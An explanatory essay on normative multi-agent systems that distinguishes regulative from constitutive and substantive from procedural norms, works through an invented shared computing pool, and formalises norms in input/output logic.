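# Substantive and procedural norms in normative multi-agent systems, and the open problems of norm specification

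## What is a norm in a multi-agent system?

A norm here is a standard of right action that binds the members of a group, not an average or typical pattern as in statistics. A normative multi-agent system is a group of software agents, sometimes with people among them, that works under explicit rules that the agents can break. Substantive norms state what the agents owe one another, while procedural norms govern how the system reaches its decisions, such as whether an agent has broken a rule. The field draws on computer science, the social sciences and deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), and has had its own meetings since 2005.

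An agent is a program that senses its environment and acts on it without a person directing each step. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) cites the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge's definition, which requires an agent to be autonomous and flexible. This means that it has some control over its own actions and internal state, reacts to changes around it, takes the initiative, and deals with other agents. A program that buys electricity for a household would qualify if it responded to a price rise, charged the battery before the evening without being prompted, and bargained with the neighbours' programs. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect what the others can get.

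Often nobody has designed the whole of a multi-agent system, and its agents come from different owners. In *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum start from the fact that whoever sets the rules has no access to the agents' internal states, and so cannot remove a goal that conflicts with the rules. The rule-setter can only state how the agents should behave, and then respond to what they do.

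Boella and colleagues define a normative multi-agent system as one in which agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and the normative system (the body of norms) specifies how and how far agents can change them. They adapted this from a 2001 definition by Jones and Carmo, who described a normative system as a set of agents whose interactions are governed by norms, though the agents can always deviate from them. Boella and colleagues object that a normative system does not contain the agents, much as a legal code does not contain the citizens, and that the older definition gives the agents no control over the norms.

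Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish a strong reading of "explicitly", on which both the agents and the system hold the norms in declarative form, from a weak one, on which the norms need only appear in the system's specification. The weak reading is useful for checking whether a finished system complies with an external law, but it risks turning every software requirement into a norm. The definition by Boella and colleagues also leaves open where norms come from. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) distinguishes norms that a designer prescribes as formal rules from norms that emerge, without central design, as agents adapt to one another. Under Boella and colleagues' definition, an emergent norm qualifies only once the system holds it as an explicit rule.

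### Norms and hard constraints

Norms are soft constraints, which agents can violate, so the designer has to specify what happens when they do. Programmers usually limit behaviour with hard constraints, which no state of the program can violate. Meyer and Wieringa, whom Boella and colleagues quote, complained in 1993 that specifications often just ruled out illegal behaviour, although it is very important to specify what should happen when it occurs. Suppose a library's software has the hard constraint "no loan lasts longer than 21 days". If a book is still on loan on day 22, the software either holds a false record or has no defined next step. If the same limit is a norm, the system can represent the late loan and perhaps charge for it.

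Andrighetto and colleagues illustrate this with train fares. A passenger can board a train without a ticket and risk a fine from an inspector, whereas a metro gate keeps ticketless passengers off the platform. They rightly add that even the gate is not a true hard constraint, because it stops most violations but a determined passenger can break it. A norm makes sense only if violating it is conceivable, so it would be pointless to forbid a logical contradiction.

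Barriers are also of little help with obligations, because they can block a forbidden action but can't make an autonomous agent perform a required one. Andrighetto and colleagues argue that to get an agent to meet an obligation, other agents have to attach consequences to its choice, as when a seller withholds the goods until the buyer pays. A designer can at least write an obligation or a prohibition as a constraint on behaviour, but a permission to open a file constrains nothing. This is one reason Boella and colleagues want a general theory of norms, for example in deontic logic, instead of new constraints for each application.

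A designer can implement a norm by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or by enforcement, which leaves them possible but detects and responds to them. Grossi and colleagues illustrate both with chess. A chess program that accepts only legal moves regiments the rules, so no player can move a rook like a bishop. In a live match, a player can make that move, and a referee has to notice it and order the player to take it back. From the agent's point of view, they write, a regimented norm "is just a fact". A sanction is a response to a violation, such as a fine, that the violator would rather avoid. Designers still face the choice between regimentation and enforcement, and *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats it as a decision about a system's architecture.

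Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, turn the gap between the possible and the permitted into a formula. A newcomer, usually a language model, moves through a grid world such as a café, where a hidden and deliberately arbitrary rule applies, for instance on which door to leave by. Every forbidden step remains executable. Let w be 1 if a step is permissible under the norm and 0 if it is not. The public sanction is then ω = 1 − w, and the newcomer's reward for the step is

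R = R_task − λω,

where R_task is what the step earns towards the newcomer's own goal and λ > 0 is the penalty. In the test episodes the shortest route always breaks the norm. The best language model finished its task without a single violation in 55.3% of them, so violations are a practical matter here as well as a logical possibility. NormGym meets only half of the definition given above, though, since the norm stays fixed and no agent can change it.

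The formula's drawback as an account of norms is that an agent that only maximises R will break a norm whenever it gains more than λ by doing so. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that learn to follow norms, argues instead that compliance is an obligation, which an agent should not trade against its task. The difference is like that between a parking fee and a parking fine, which may cost the driver the same amount, though only the fine implies that she should have parked elsewhere.

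### Regulative and constitutive norms

The norms so far have all been regulative norms, which are obligations, prohibitions and permissions that govern what agents do. Deontic logicians write these as O, F and P and commonly define them in terms of one another. F p, a prohibition of p, is equivalent to O ¬p, an obligation that p not be the case. P p, a permission of p, is equivalent to ¬O ¬p, the absence of an obligation that p not be the case.

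A constitutive norm defines what something counts as, in the form "X counts as Y in context C", and does not itself require anyone to do anything. The idea comes from the philosopher John Searle, who used it to explain how institutions arise from physical events. In a shoplifting example from *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, taking an item and leaving the store without paying counts as stealing the item, in the context that the person is not the store's manager. Leaving the store is a brute fact, which holds without any rule, while the theft is an institutional fact, which holds only because a rule (or an act that a rule authorises) makes it so.

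The example is a little loose, because "without paying" already presupposes money and prices. A stricter brute fact would be that a person walked through a door with a tin in her pocket. But this matters little, since institutional facts can themselves count as further institutional facts, as *Governing Governance* (2017) notes, and such rules can form long chains. De Vos's introductory lecture slides, *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), give a cleaner first step, in which clicking "buy it now" on a shopping site counts as an offer to buy at the stated price. If the seller accepts, the offer and acceptance together may count as a contract.

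Regulative norms need constitutive norms because regulative norms mostly use institutional terms. Sensors and logs record brute facts, so "do not steal" applies to no recorded event until a rule defines what counts as stealing. Grossi and colleagues make the same point about "personal data", since an institution must define which data the term covers before it can regulate their treatment.

An act can also break a regulative norm and still be valid under a constitutive one. Andrighetto and colleagues repeat the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a couple of mixed faith unless both promise to raise their children in its religion. He performs the ceremony without the promise. He has broken a regulative norm and may be penalized, but the couple are married because the church's constitutive norms give him the power to create that institutional fact even when he lacks permission.

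Most norms are conditional, and a conditional norm obliges someone only when its condition is met. Under the norm "If one causes damage, one has to provide compensation", a driver who backs her car into a fence has an obligation to pay for it. The step from a conditional norm and the present facts to an obligation that now applies is called detachment. In symbols, O(p | q), "p is obligatory if q", together with q, gives O p. *Normative Systems in Computer Science* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2009) includes among its guidelines for the field that norms should be kept distinct from obligations, prohibitions and permissions. In the fence example, the norm existed before the accident and will remain after the payment, while the driver's obligation lasts only from the accident until she pays. Some detached norms apply only while their condition holds. For example, a ban on smoking in public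 buildings binds a visitor only while she is inside.

An obligation's deadline matters too, because without one, a debtor who has not paid could always say he will pay later. De Vos writes an obligation with three parts: something to do, an event or condition before which to do it, and a violation event that occurs if the agent has not done it by then.

### A shared pool of computing

The following example is invented, but the setting is not far-fetched. Singh, Arrott and colleagues, in *The Uses of Norms*, describe the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million research project in which independent institutions share instruments, storage and computing. They consider a guard that lets only compliant actions through, and for participants who are too independent for that, a monitor that detects violations so that somebody can deal with them. The invented case is much smaller.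 Ten agents share a pool of 100 units of computing per round, under four rules:

1. No agent may take more than 10 units in a round.
2. A logged transfer from the pool to an agent counts as use by that agent.
3. A monitor must report every overdraw, that is, every use above the cap, before the next round opens.
4. A change of the cap needs a two-thirds vote of the ten agents.

The limit of 100 units is a brute fact about the hardware, not a rule, so no agent can violate it. The cap of 10 units per agent is a rule, and an agent can violate it because the pool supplies any amount it has left. If one agent takes 13 units, 87 remain for the other nine, who could otherwise have had 90 between them. A designer could regiment the cap by making the pool block an agent's eleventh unit, but in this example the designer has not done so.

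The cap is a regulative norm, specifically a prohibition. It has all the parts that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright required of a complete prescription, as Andrighetto and colleagues list them: the addressees (each of the ten agents), the act (taking more than 10 units), the circumstances (any round), and whether the act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden (here, forbidden).

The rule on transfers is constitutive. The log shows 13 units going to an agent, so under this rule the agent has used 13 units, even if it left them idle. More troubling, an agent that drew units without a log entry would count as having used none, even if it ran computations on them, so the cap protects the other agents only to the extent that the log is accurate.

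The 13 units in the log are an overdraw, so the monitor's conditional duty detaches into an obligation to report this agent before the next round. The monitor is also an agent, separate from the ten and with no share in the pool, and it breaks a norm itself if it fails to report. None of the four rules sanctions the overdrawing agent, since a report alone is not a sanction. A fifth rule could do so, for instance by cutting the agent's allowance in the next round.

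The voting rule gives the agents a way to change the norms, which is the second half of Boella and colleagues' definition. A change needs two thirds of the votes, so at least seven of the ten agents must support it. If seven agents vote for a cap of 12, their votes count as a change of the cap, and an agent that takes 12 units in the next round violates no norm. If only six vote for it, the cap stays at 10 and taking 12 units is an overdraw. The vote changes only institutional facts, so under a cap of 12 the ten agents could lawfully try to take a total of 120 units from a pool that still holds 100.

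## What makes a norm substantive or procedural?

In the computing pool, the cap binds the ten agents. The duty to report binds the monitor and would serve no purpose without the cap. Lawyers would call the cap substantive and the duty to report procedural. Substantive law defines people's rights and duties, such as the duty not to hit anyone, while procedural law defines how courts and officials enforce those rights and duties and settle disputes about them.

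### The distinction in law

Battery, the unlawful use of force on another person, has much the same substance in American criminal and civil law, but the procedure differs. As Herstein and Malcai point out in *The Procedure of Morality* (2024), a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil court needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than not. A defendant can therefore be acquitted in criminal court and still owe the victim damages for the same act.

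The philosopher Jeremy Bentham called procedural law "adjective law", and he attacked its Scottish and English forms in *Scotch Reform*, a response to a government plan of 1806. *‘Corruptions In the Administration of Justice’* (Draper, 2004) explains that Bentham gave procedure only two ends. The direct end is to give effect to the substantive law, which a court can fail to do by deciding wrongly or by dismissing a case on a technicality before looking at any evidence. The collateral end is to avoid needless delay, vexation and expense. Bentham denied that procedure should also shield the innocent, because he thought well-framed substantive law should do that.

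The distinction between substantive and procedural rules has practical consequences in law. Since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), American federal courts hearing claims under state law have applied the state's substantive law but federal procedure, so they have to decide which kind each rule is. One of the judges in that case called the line between the two "hazy". A time limit for suing, for example, governs how a claimant may use the courts, but it also affects her substantive right, because she can do little to enforce that right once the limit has passed.

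### Hart's primary and secondary rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a related distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Primary rules require people to do things or to refrain from them. Hart imagined a community that had only primary rules, where nobody could settle doubts about what the rules were, change them deliberately, or decide authoritatively whether someone had broken one. Secondary rules, which are rules about the primary rules, remedy these three defects. A rule of recognition supplies the test for whether something is a rule of the system, for instance that Parliament enacted it. Rules of change give people the power to make, amend and repeal rules. Rules of adjudication give people the power to decide authoritatively whether someone has broken a rule, and set the procedure they must follow.

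By this standard, the computing pool is poorly equipped. It has a rule of change only for the cap. The monitor reports overdraws, but no agent has the power to settle a dispute over a report, so the pool has no rule of adjudication. If somebody circulated a fifth rule, the agents would have no test for whether it was valid.

Secondary rules and procedural law overlap only partly. Herstein and Malcai treat Hart's rules of change as procedural, citing the rule that a bill needs a simple majority in the House of Representatives. But Hart put the rules by which private people make wills and contracts close to the rules of change, and lawyers count much of that as substantive law. Some procedural rules also fall outside Hart's secondary rules. He held that rules of adjudication confer powers and do not impose duties, although further rules may oblige a judge to use her powers. The monitor's duty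 to report resembles one of these further rules. Designers of multi-agent systems need such rules because an autonomous agent with the power to punish may never use it.

### Norms for agents with a role in the system

Boella and van der Torre (2008), in *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems*, borrowed the term "procedural norm" from law with this problem in mind. They define procedural norms in an institutional sense, as instrumental norms addressed to agents that play a role in the normative system, for example to motivate them to recognise violations or apply sanctions. In law the addressees are people such as legislators, lawyers and police officers, and in software they are agents such as the pool's monitor. The norms are instrumental because they serve a social order that other norms specify, namely the system's obligations, permissions and counts-as rules.

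The definition also combines power with duty by giving an agent in such a role both the authority to create an institutional fact, such as the fact that a violation has occurred, and the goal of doing so when the conditions hold. Boella and van der Torre call this combination delegation of power. Hart's rules of adjudication alone would give the agent only the authority.

A norm is procedural in the institutional sense because of its addressee and purpose, not its logical form. For example, a judge's duty to convict once the prosecution has proved guilt is written O(convict | guilt proved) in the notation for conditional norms. This has the same form as O(compensate | damage), the driver's duty to pay for the fence, so nobody could tell from the formulas alone which of the two binds an official. A procedural norm also doesn't have to be an obligation. A rule that the monitor's report counts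 as a formal accusation would be constitutive, and it too would serve to enforce the cap.

### Norms on how to decide

Other writers use "procedural" in the decision sense, for norms on the steps by which someone reaches a decision, whatever the decision is and whether or not that person holds an office. Substantive norms then limit what agents may achieve.

Herstein and Malcai give the most careful account of a similar distinction. For them, a procedural norm is a norm about other norms, concerns how someone engages with those norms, and is neutral on the outcome. Someone can engage with norms by deliberating about them, applying them or making them. The criminal standard of proof governs deliberation, the right to a speedy and public trial governs application, and the majority requirement for a bill governs the making of norms. A neutral norm can still affect the outcome. A stricter standard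 of proof leads to fewer convictions, but it does not by itself give the court a reason to convict or acquit a particular defendant.

A norm exists to favour something, and Herstein and Malcai argue that a procedural norm favours a way of proceeding and is neutral only about the outcome. This seems right, since a rule that a meeting must hear both sides before it votes is quite demanding even though it favours no particular vote.

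Herstein and Malcai's account excludes much that ordinary English would call procedural. For example, they class as substantive a legal rule that requires physicians to follow a set protocol when giving patients medical information, because the rule fixes what physicians owe their patients. They class as procedural a rule that courts should rely on expert testimony to work out what the standard of care requires of a physician. The decision sense of "procedural" also excludes the protocol, since it governs a disclosure and not a decision. However, the decision sense is wider than Herstein and Malcai's account in one respect, because it covers decisions that have nothing to do with norms, such as a group's vote on which computing job to run first.

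In multi-agent research, *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems* (Pitt, Busquets and Riveret, 2013) uses the decision sense. It studies systems in which agents with different owners share resources and set their own rules, and its model of a procedure is *Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual for running meetings. Its vocabulary is not quite uniform, since it uses "procedural justice" when discussing whether such rules are fit for purpose but puts an agent's right to vote on the rules that affect it under "natural justice".

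One of their experiments contains both a substantive norm and a norm that is procedural in both senses. Each of the n agents in a cluster has some resources and decides what share r_i, between 0 and 1, to contribute to a common fund. The payoff of agent i is

u_i = (a/n) Σ_j r_j + b(1 − r_i), with a > b and a/n < b.

The first term is the agent's equal share of the fund's yield, and the second is what the agent gains from the resources it keeps. Suppose n = 10, a = 2 and b = 1. An agent that contributes everything gives up 1 and gets back only 0.2 from its own contribution, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. Yet each agent earns 2 if all ten contribute everything, and only 1 if nobody contributes.

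The cluster therefore forbids agents to contribute less than the average of the previous round, which is a substantive norm in either sense. The members elect a monitor and vote on whether it may exclude rule-breakers at its own discretion or must first call a jury vote. The requirement to call a jury vote is procedural in the institutional sense, because it binds an agent with a role in the system and helps enforce the contribution rule. It is also procedural in the decision sense, because it governs the steps towards a decision and favours neither result.

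### Where the two senses disagree

A judge's duty to convict once the prosecution has proved guilt is procedural in the institutional sense, because it binds an official and serves the criminal law. In the decision sense it is substantive, because it determines what the verdict must be. Herstein and Malcai also classify a similar norm as substantive, namely that it is wrong to punish someone for a permissible act. That norm is about other norms, but it fixes the outcome. The standard of proof is procedural in both senses, because it binds the judge while she is still deciding.

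A voting rule that binds every member of a group alike is procedural only in the sense that it governs how the group decides. For example, a rule that ten agents must choose by majority vote which job to run first gives none of them an official role and enforces no other norm.

The table sorts the four rules of the computing pool.

| Rule of the pool | Logical form | Procedural in the institutional sense? | Procedural in the decision sense? |
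|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No agent may take more than 10 units in a round | Prohibition | No | No |
| 2. A logged transfer counts as use | Constitutive norm | No | No |
| 3. The monitor must report every overdraw before the next round | Obligation | Yes | No |
| 4. A change of the cap needs a two-thirds vote | Constitutive norm | No | Yes |

Only the cap is a simple case. The rule on transfers is substantive because it defines what the cap forbids. With slightly different wording, it would be procedural in both senses, like the rule on expert testimony. Suppose it required the monitor to rely on the log when working out how much an agent has used. The log would then be evidence of use rather than the definition of it, and an agent that drew units without a log entry would have broken the cap even though the monitor couldn't prove it.

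The duty to report fails the test for the decision sense because it prescribes the result by requiring the monitor to report any overdraw. A duty to hear the accused agent before deciding whether to report would pass, since the monitor could comply with it and then decide either way. The deadline in rule 3 is harder to classify. If the pool had a judge that decided on sanctions, reporting by the deadline would be a step towards that decision, but in the current pool nobody decides anything after the report.

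The voting rule is the most debatable entry. Boella and van der Torre include legislators among the people whom procedural norms address in law, and the ten agents legislate when they vote on the cap, so the rule could also be called procedural in the institutional sense. But if mere membership counted as a role in the normative system, that sense would no longer pick out the agents that the system relies on to make its other norms effective. It's better to reserve it for roles that only some agents hold.

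The political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, divided rules by level. Pitt and colleagues build on this division, which does not match either sense of the substantive/procedural distinction. Operational rules cover monitoring and who may take what. Collective-choice rules cover how members select and adapt the operational rules, enforce rules, and resolve disputes. Constitutional rules cover who may take part in determining the collective-choice rules. The cap and the monitor's duty are both operational rules, although only the monitor's duty is procedural in the institutional sense. The voting rule is a collective-choice rule.

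The distinction between substantive and procedural norms is also independent of the one between norms on states and norms on actions. People can confuse the two because a norm about results sounds substantive and a norm about conduct sounds procedural. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) lists whether a norm regulates an agent's action or the state of the environment as a property of any norm. Deontic logicians distinguish what an agent ought to do from what ought to be the case, and Pigozzi and van der Torre include that contrast as a separate item in a list of fifteen challenges for their field. The cap is a substantive norm on actions, and a requirement that 5 units remain in the pool at the end of each round would be a substantive norm on states. The monitor's duty to report is a procedural norm on actions in the institutional sense, and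 a duty to ensure that the file of overdraws is complete when each round opens would be a procedural norm on states.

### Procedural justice

Procedural justice is a standard for judging procedures. Pitt and colleagues include fairness, transparency and cost in this standard. It is not the same as a procedural norm, because a voting rule that gave one agent all the votes would be unfair but just as procedural as a fair one.

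They also adopt the philosopher John Rawls's division of procedural justice into perfect, imperfect and pure. Perfect procedural justice has a test of a fair outcome apart from the procedure, and a procedure that is sure to meet it, as when the child who cuts the cake has to take the last slice. Imperfect procedural justice has such a test but no procedure that is sure to meet it. In a criminal trial, for example, the defendant either committed the crime or did not, but no method of trial always finds out which. Pure procedural justice has no test apart from the procedure, as with a fair lottery.

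The monitor's reports are a case of imperfect procedural justice, because the log can be wrong. The vote on the cap is not pure procedural justice, which would make whatever cap the seven agents chose the right one. Even after a flawless vote, anyone could criticise a cap of 12 for allowing more than the hardware can supply.

Pitt and colleagues take a problem about mistaken outcomes from the legal scholar Lawrence Solum. Solum's "easy" problem is how to produce accurate outcomes at an acceptable cost, which is roughly what Bentham asked of procedure. His "hard" problem is why people should comply with a judgment they think is mistaken, given that no procedure is always accurate. The fact that a procedure is usually right gives the losing side little reason to comply. Solum therefore adds a principle of participation to the principle of accuracy, requiring that the people bound by a judgment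 have had an adequate part in the proceedings. If he is right, Bentham's account of the ends of procedure was too narrow.

Social psychologists approach this question by studying how people perceive procedures. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler writes that people judge a procedure by how fairly decisions are made, which includes having a voice and a neutral decision-maker, and by how fairly they are treated, which includes trust and respect. It is doubtful how far this applies to software, because a program responds to having had a voice only if it was designed or trained to do so. Participation may therefore increase compliance less among programs than among people, though it would still matter to the programs' owners.

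The resources needed to run a procedure may matter more in software than in court. In some of the systems that Pitt and colleagues describe, such as networks of battery-powered sensors, the agents must run the procedure on the same resources they are sharing out. If checking one agent's log took one unit of computing, the monitor would use 10 units per round to check all ten agents, leaving 90 for agents whose allowances add up to 100.

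### Are procedural norms just substantive norms for officials?

The monitor owes the ten agents a duty to report, much as they owe one another compliance with the cap. One might conclude that procedural norms are simply the substantive norms that apply to officials. Herstein and Malcai quote Larry Alexander making a similar claim about rights: "procedural rights just are substantive rights."

Herstein and Malcai discuss a version of the objection based on wording. Their standard example is a norm for a court determining whether it *ought* to convict, which could be rewritten as a norm for a court determining *whether to* convict. The rewritten norm mentions no other norm, so it looks like an ordinary rule of conduct. They reply that the rewriting hides what the judge is doing. A judge who convicts because the law requires it is following a norm about what she ought to decide, whereas a judge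 who convicts because a violent mob demands it may be acting on a reason that involves no such norm.

That reply is sound, but a designer has a more practical reason to keep the reference to the other norm. Suppose someone rewrote rule 3 as "the monitor must report every agent that takes more than 10 units". As long as the cap is 10, both versions require the same reports. If seven agents then vote to raise the cap to 12, an agent that takes 11 units violates nothing, but the rewritten rule still obliges the monitor to report it. The original rule requires a report of every overdraw, so nobody has to amend it when the cap changes.

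The dependence is also one-way. If the agents abolished the cap, the monitor would have nothing to report, but if they abolished the duty to report, the cap would still bind all ten of them, though perhaps to little effect. The objection is correct that a duty on an official is a duty like any other, but the institutional sense classifies norms by what they are for and whom they bind, not by the kind of duty they impose.

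The objection does show that the classification is relative. Suppose an auditor had to look for overdraws that the monitor failed to report. The auditor would be enforcing the monitor's duty, so that duty would be substantive relative to the auditor's, just as the cap is substantive relative to the monitor's. A designer who labels a norm "procedural" in the institutional sense should therefore specify which norm it serves.

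## How can both kinds be written in one logic?

In the computing pool, the monitor's duty to report an overdraw depends on the cap, and the cap depends on the rule about what counts as use. A logic that covered only one of these rules could not express the connections between them. In their 2008 article on substantive and procedural norms, Boella and van der Torre write all three kinds of rule in input/output logic, which treats norms as rules leading from conditions to results. They had already defined delegation of power, which is central to their account, in *Delegation of Power in Normative Multiagent Systems* (2006).

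### Norms as pairs

The statement "the agent took 13 units" is true or false, but the norm "no agent may take more than 10 units" is neither. Agents can follow or break the norm, and critics can judge it by other norms. Deontic logicians still tend to combine norms with "and", "or" and "not" as if they had truth values. For example, they usually define a permission as ¬O ¬p, which negates an obligation. Makinson and van der Torre (2003), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, point out that Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen noticed this problem in the 1930s, and that logicians made no serious attempt to solve it until 1963.

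Input/output logic avoids the problem by treating a norm as an ordered pair (a, x) rather than a formula, where a is a condition and x is what the norm requires under that condition. A normative code is a set G of such pairs, and it turns facts into requirements. Logic only prepares the facts that go in and unpacks the requirements that come out, a role that Makinson and van der Torre compare to a secretary's.

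Let A be the set of facts, and let Cn(A) be everything that follows from A in classical logic. Let G(A) be the set of every x for which G contains a pair (a, x) with a in A. The simplest operation is

out1(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))).

To compute it, one works out what the facts imply, collects the results of all the pairs whose conditions hold, and then works out what those results imply.

A pair (a, x) can also stand for a constitutive norm, where a gives rise to the institutional fact x. Suppose the pool's log shows a transfer of 13 units to one agent. The pair (log, use) makes the logged transfer count as use of 13 units, and the pair (use, overdraw) makes that use count as an overdraw. Given log, out1 yields use but not overdraw, because use was not among the inputs. Deriving overdraw requires an operation that feeds results back in as inputs.

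Makinson and van der Torre build four operations from five proof rules, each of which derives new pairs from old ones:

- Strengthening the input (SI): from (a, x) to (b, x), if b implies a. If every overdraw requires a report, so does an overdraw at night.
- Conjoining outputs (AND): from (a, x) and (a, y) to (a, x ∧ y).
- Weakening the output (WO): from (a, x) to (a, y), if x implies y.
- Disjoining inputs (OR): from (a, x) and (b, x) to (a ∨ b, x). If a disk fault requires an alert and a network fault does too, then a fault of one sort or the other requires an alert, even if nobody knows which it is.
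- Cumulative transitivity (CT): from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y). This is the rule that feeds results back in.

The table matches these rules with Parent, Gabbay and van der Torre's set-based definitions. A complete set of formulas is either the set of all formulas or a consistent set that would become inconsistent if any other formula were added. The sign ∩ means that the output contains only what all the sets described have in common.

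| Operation | Proof rules | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| out1, simple-minded | SI, AND, WO | Cn(G(Cn(A))) |
| out2, basic | SI, AND, WO, OR | ∩ Cn(G(V)), for every complete V that contains A |
| out3, reusable | SI, AND, WO, CT | ∩ Cn(G(B)), for every B that contains A, Cn(B) and G(B) |
| out4, basic reusable | SI, AND, WO, OR, CT | ∩ Cn(G(V)), for every complete V that contains A and G(V) |

In the log example, the smallest set B that qualifies for out3 contains log, use and overdraw, along with everything they imply. Applying the two pairs to B gives use and overdraw, so the output contains both of them but not log.

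### Why facts should not come out as results

The output excludes log by design. None of the four operations has the identity rule, which would add the pair (a, a) for every a and so include every input fact in the output. Identity is wrong for obligations, since a theft would then make theft obligatory.

Identity causes more serious problems when combined with OR. Makinson and van der Torre show that adding identity turns both out2 and out4 into classical logic, with each pair (a, x) replaced by the statement "if a, then x". This happens because identity includes an input such as "overdraw and no report" in the output alongside the requirement to report, and anything follows from the contradiction. The pool's duty to report would become the statement that if there is an overdraw, there is a report. The lack of a report would then imply that no overdraw had happened, so a monitor that neglected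 to report agents would clear them of overdrawing.

The objection to identity is different for constitutive norms. In *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre correct an earlier version of their model in which every fact A counted as A. They argue that counts-as rules classify brute facts under legal categories, so a brute fact cannot itself be one of the categories. They compare this separation to data abstraction in programming, where programs use a type of data without access to how it is stored, so a programmer can change the storage without changing the programs.

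The model uses out3, the only one of the four operations that has CT without OR. The stated reason for the choice is that out3 lacks identity, but the other three operations lack it too. The model needs CT because institutional facts build on one another, as the overdraw builds on the use. OR would add reasoning by cases and make the output harder to compute. Without it, a program can apply the rules, add the results to the input, and repeat until nothing new appears. The model's version is simpler still, because each condition is a set of elementary facts or their negations and each result is a single such fact or negation, so it needs only the rules SI and CT.

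### A normative system with goals and beliefs

If every norm is a pair, something else has to separate regulative norms, such as "nobody may enter another's property", from constitutive ones, such as "a fenced field counts as property". In *Regulative and Constitutive Norms in Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella and van der Torre do this by treating the normative system metaphorically as an agent, n, whose goals are the regulative norms and whose beliefs are the constitutive ones. These goals and beliefs are public, unlike a person's, because n exists only insofar as the real agents accept it and jointly ascribe the goals and beliefs to it. The metaphor also lets an agent that is considering a violation treat its choice as a move in a game against n and predict whether n will sanction it.

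In the formal model, each agent has decision variables, which are the actions under its control. All other facts, brute or institutional, are parameters. Desires, goals and beliefs are sets of conditional rules, here D_n, G_n and B_n for the normative system. A fact x counts as y in context C if and only if

C ∪ {x} → y ∈ out(B_n),

which means that n's beliefs yield the institutional fact y from C and x. (The full definitions also contain an order of priority among conflicting rules.)

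The running example in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems* is a society where a person acquires a field by fencing it. The system has the belief fenced → property and the goal property → ¬trespass. Suppose someone walks into a fenced field, so that the set S of brute facts is {fenced, trespass}. The beliefs yield property, and the model then works out what the goals yield:

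out(G_n, out(B_n, S) ∪ S).

The formula has to add S again because the beliefs lack identity. The beliefs derive property from fenced, but they do not output trespass, which the goals need to derive a violation.

Sun and van der Torre, in *Combining Constitutive and Regulative Norms in Input/Output Logic*, call this arrangement throughput. They compare it with a "simple-minded" combination, in which the regulative norms receive only institutional facts. Their example comes from a story by the legal philosopher Alf Ross, in which anyone who has eaten the chief's food is "tû-tû" and must undergo purification. They add a regulative norm that anyone who has eaten the chief's food should say sorry. Throughput yields both duties, but the simple-minded combination yields only the duty to undergo purification, because the brute fact of eating never reaches the added norm.

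They also describe a version that labels each obligation with the institutional facts behind it. If a piece of paper counts as a contract and a contract requires payment, the output is "pay", labelled "contract". Someone who disputes the bill can then argue either that there is no duty to pay or that the paper was never a contract. Pigozzi and van der Torre develop a similar idea in *Arguing About Constitutive and Regulative Norms* (2018). They build arguments from triples of a brute fact, an institutional fact and a deontic fact (such as an obligation).

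A designer could omit the category of property, since the goal fenced → ¬trespass would forbid the same acts. Boella and van der Torre show that for their example the two designs produce the same violations in every brute situation. The designs differ in how easy they are to change. If inherited fields should also count as property, one new belief extends every norm about property to them, while the purely regulative design needs a change to each norm. An exception for fields beside a river is a permission to enter fenced land in the purely regulative design, but with constitutive norms it can be a rule that such land is not property. Constitutive norms are therefore worth the extra rules when many regulative norms share a condition or when the classification changes often.

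### What an obligation consists of

Boella and van der Torre define an obligation as more than a goal, using six clauses. The formula O_an(x, s | Y) means that in context Y agent a must bring about x, under threat of sanction s. Here ~x is the opposite of x, and V(~x, a) is the recognition of ~x as a violation by a. The goal distribution GD assigns goals of the system n to particular agents, so GD(a) is the set of those goals for which a is responsible.

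1. Y → x ∈ out(D_n) ∩ out(GD(a)). In context Y, n desires x and has made a responsible for it.
2. Y ∪ {~x} → V(~x, a) ∈ out(D_n) ∩ out(G_n). If x does not come about, n has the desire and the goal to recognise a violation by a.
3. ⊤ → ¬V(~x, a) ∈ out(D_n). In every situation (⊤ is a condition that always holds), n desires that there be no violation.
4. Y ∪ {V(~x, a)} → s ∈ out(D_n) ∩ out(G_n). Once n has recognised the violation, it has the desire and the goal to apply the sanction.
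5. Y → ~s ∈ out(D_n). Otherwise, n desires not to apply it.
6. Y → ~s ∈ out(D_a). Agent a desires not to suffer it.

Clauses 3 and 5 keep the system from accusing and punishing agents that have done nothing wrong. Clause 6 makes s a sanction.

The six clauses already contain both kinds of norm. Clause 1 is the substantive norm. Clauses 2 and 4 serve it, and Boella and van der Torre describe them as instrumental norms, the term they later used to define procedural norms. However, neither of these two clauses applies to an official yet.

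Clause 1 also matters for a known objection to CT. Sun and van der Torre consider a seller who must deliver goods once a customer orders them, (order, deliver), and a customer who must pay once she has ordered the goods and they have been delivered, (order ∧ deliver, pay). CT derives (order, pay), so the customer would owe money even if the goods never arrived. They replace CT with a rule that derives only (order, deliver ∧ pay), which keeps payment tied to delivery.

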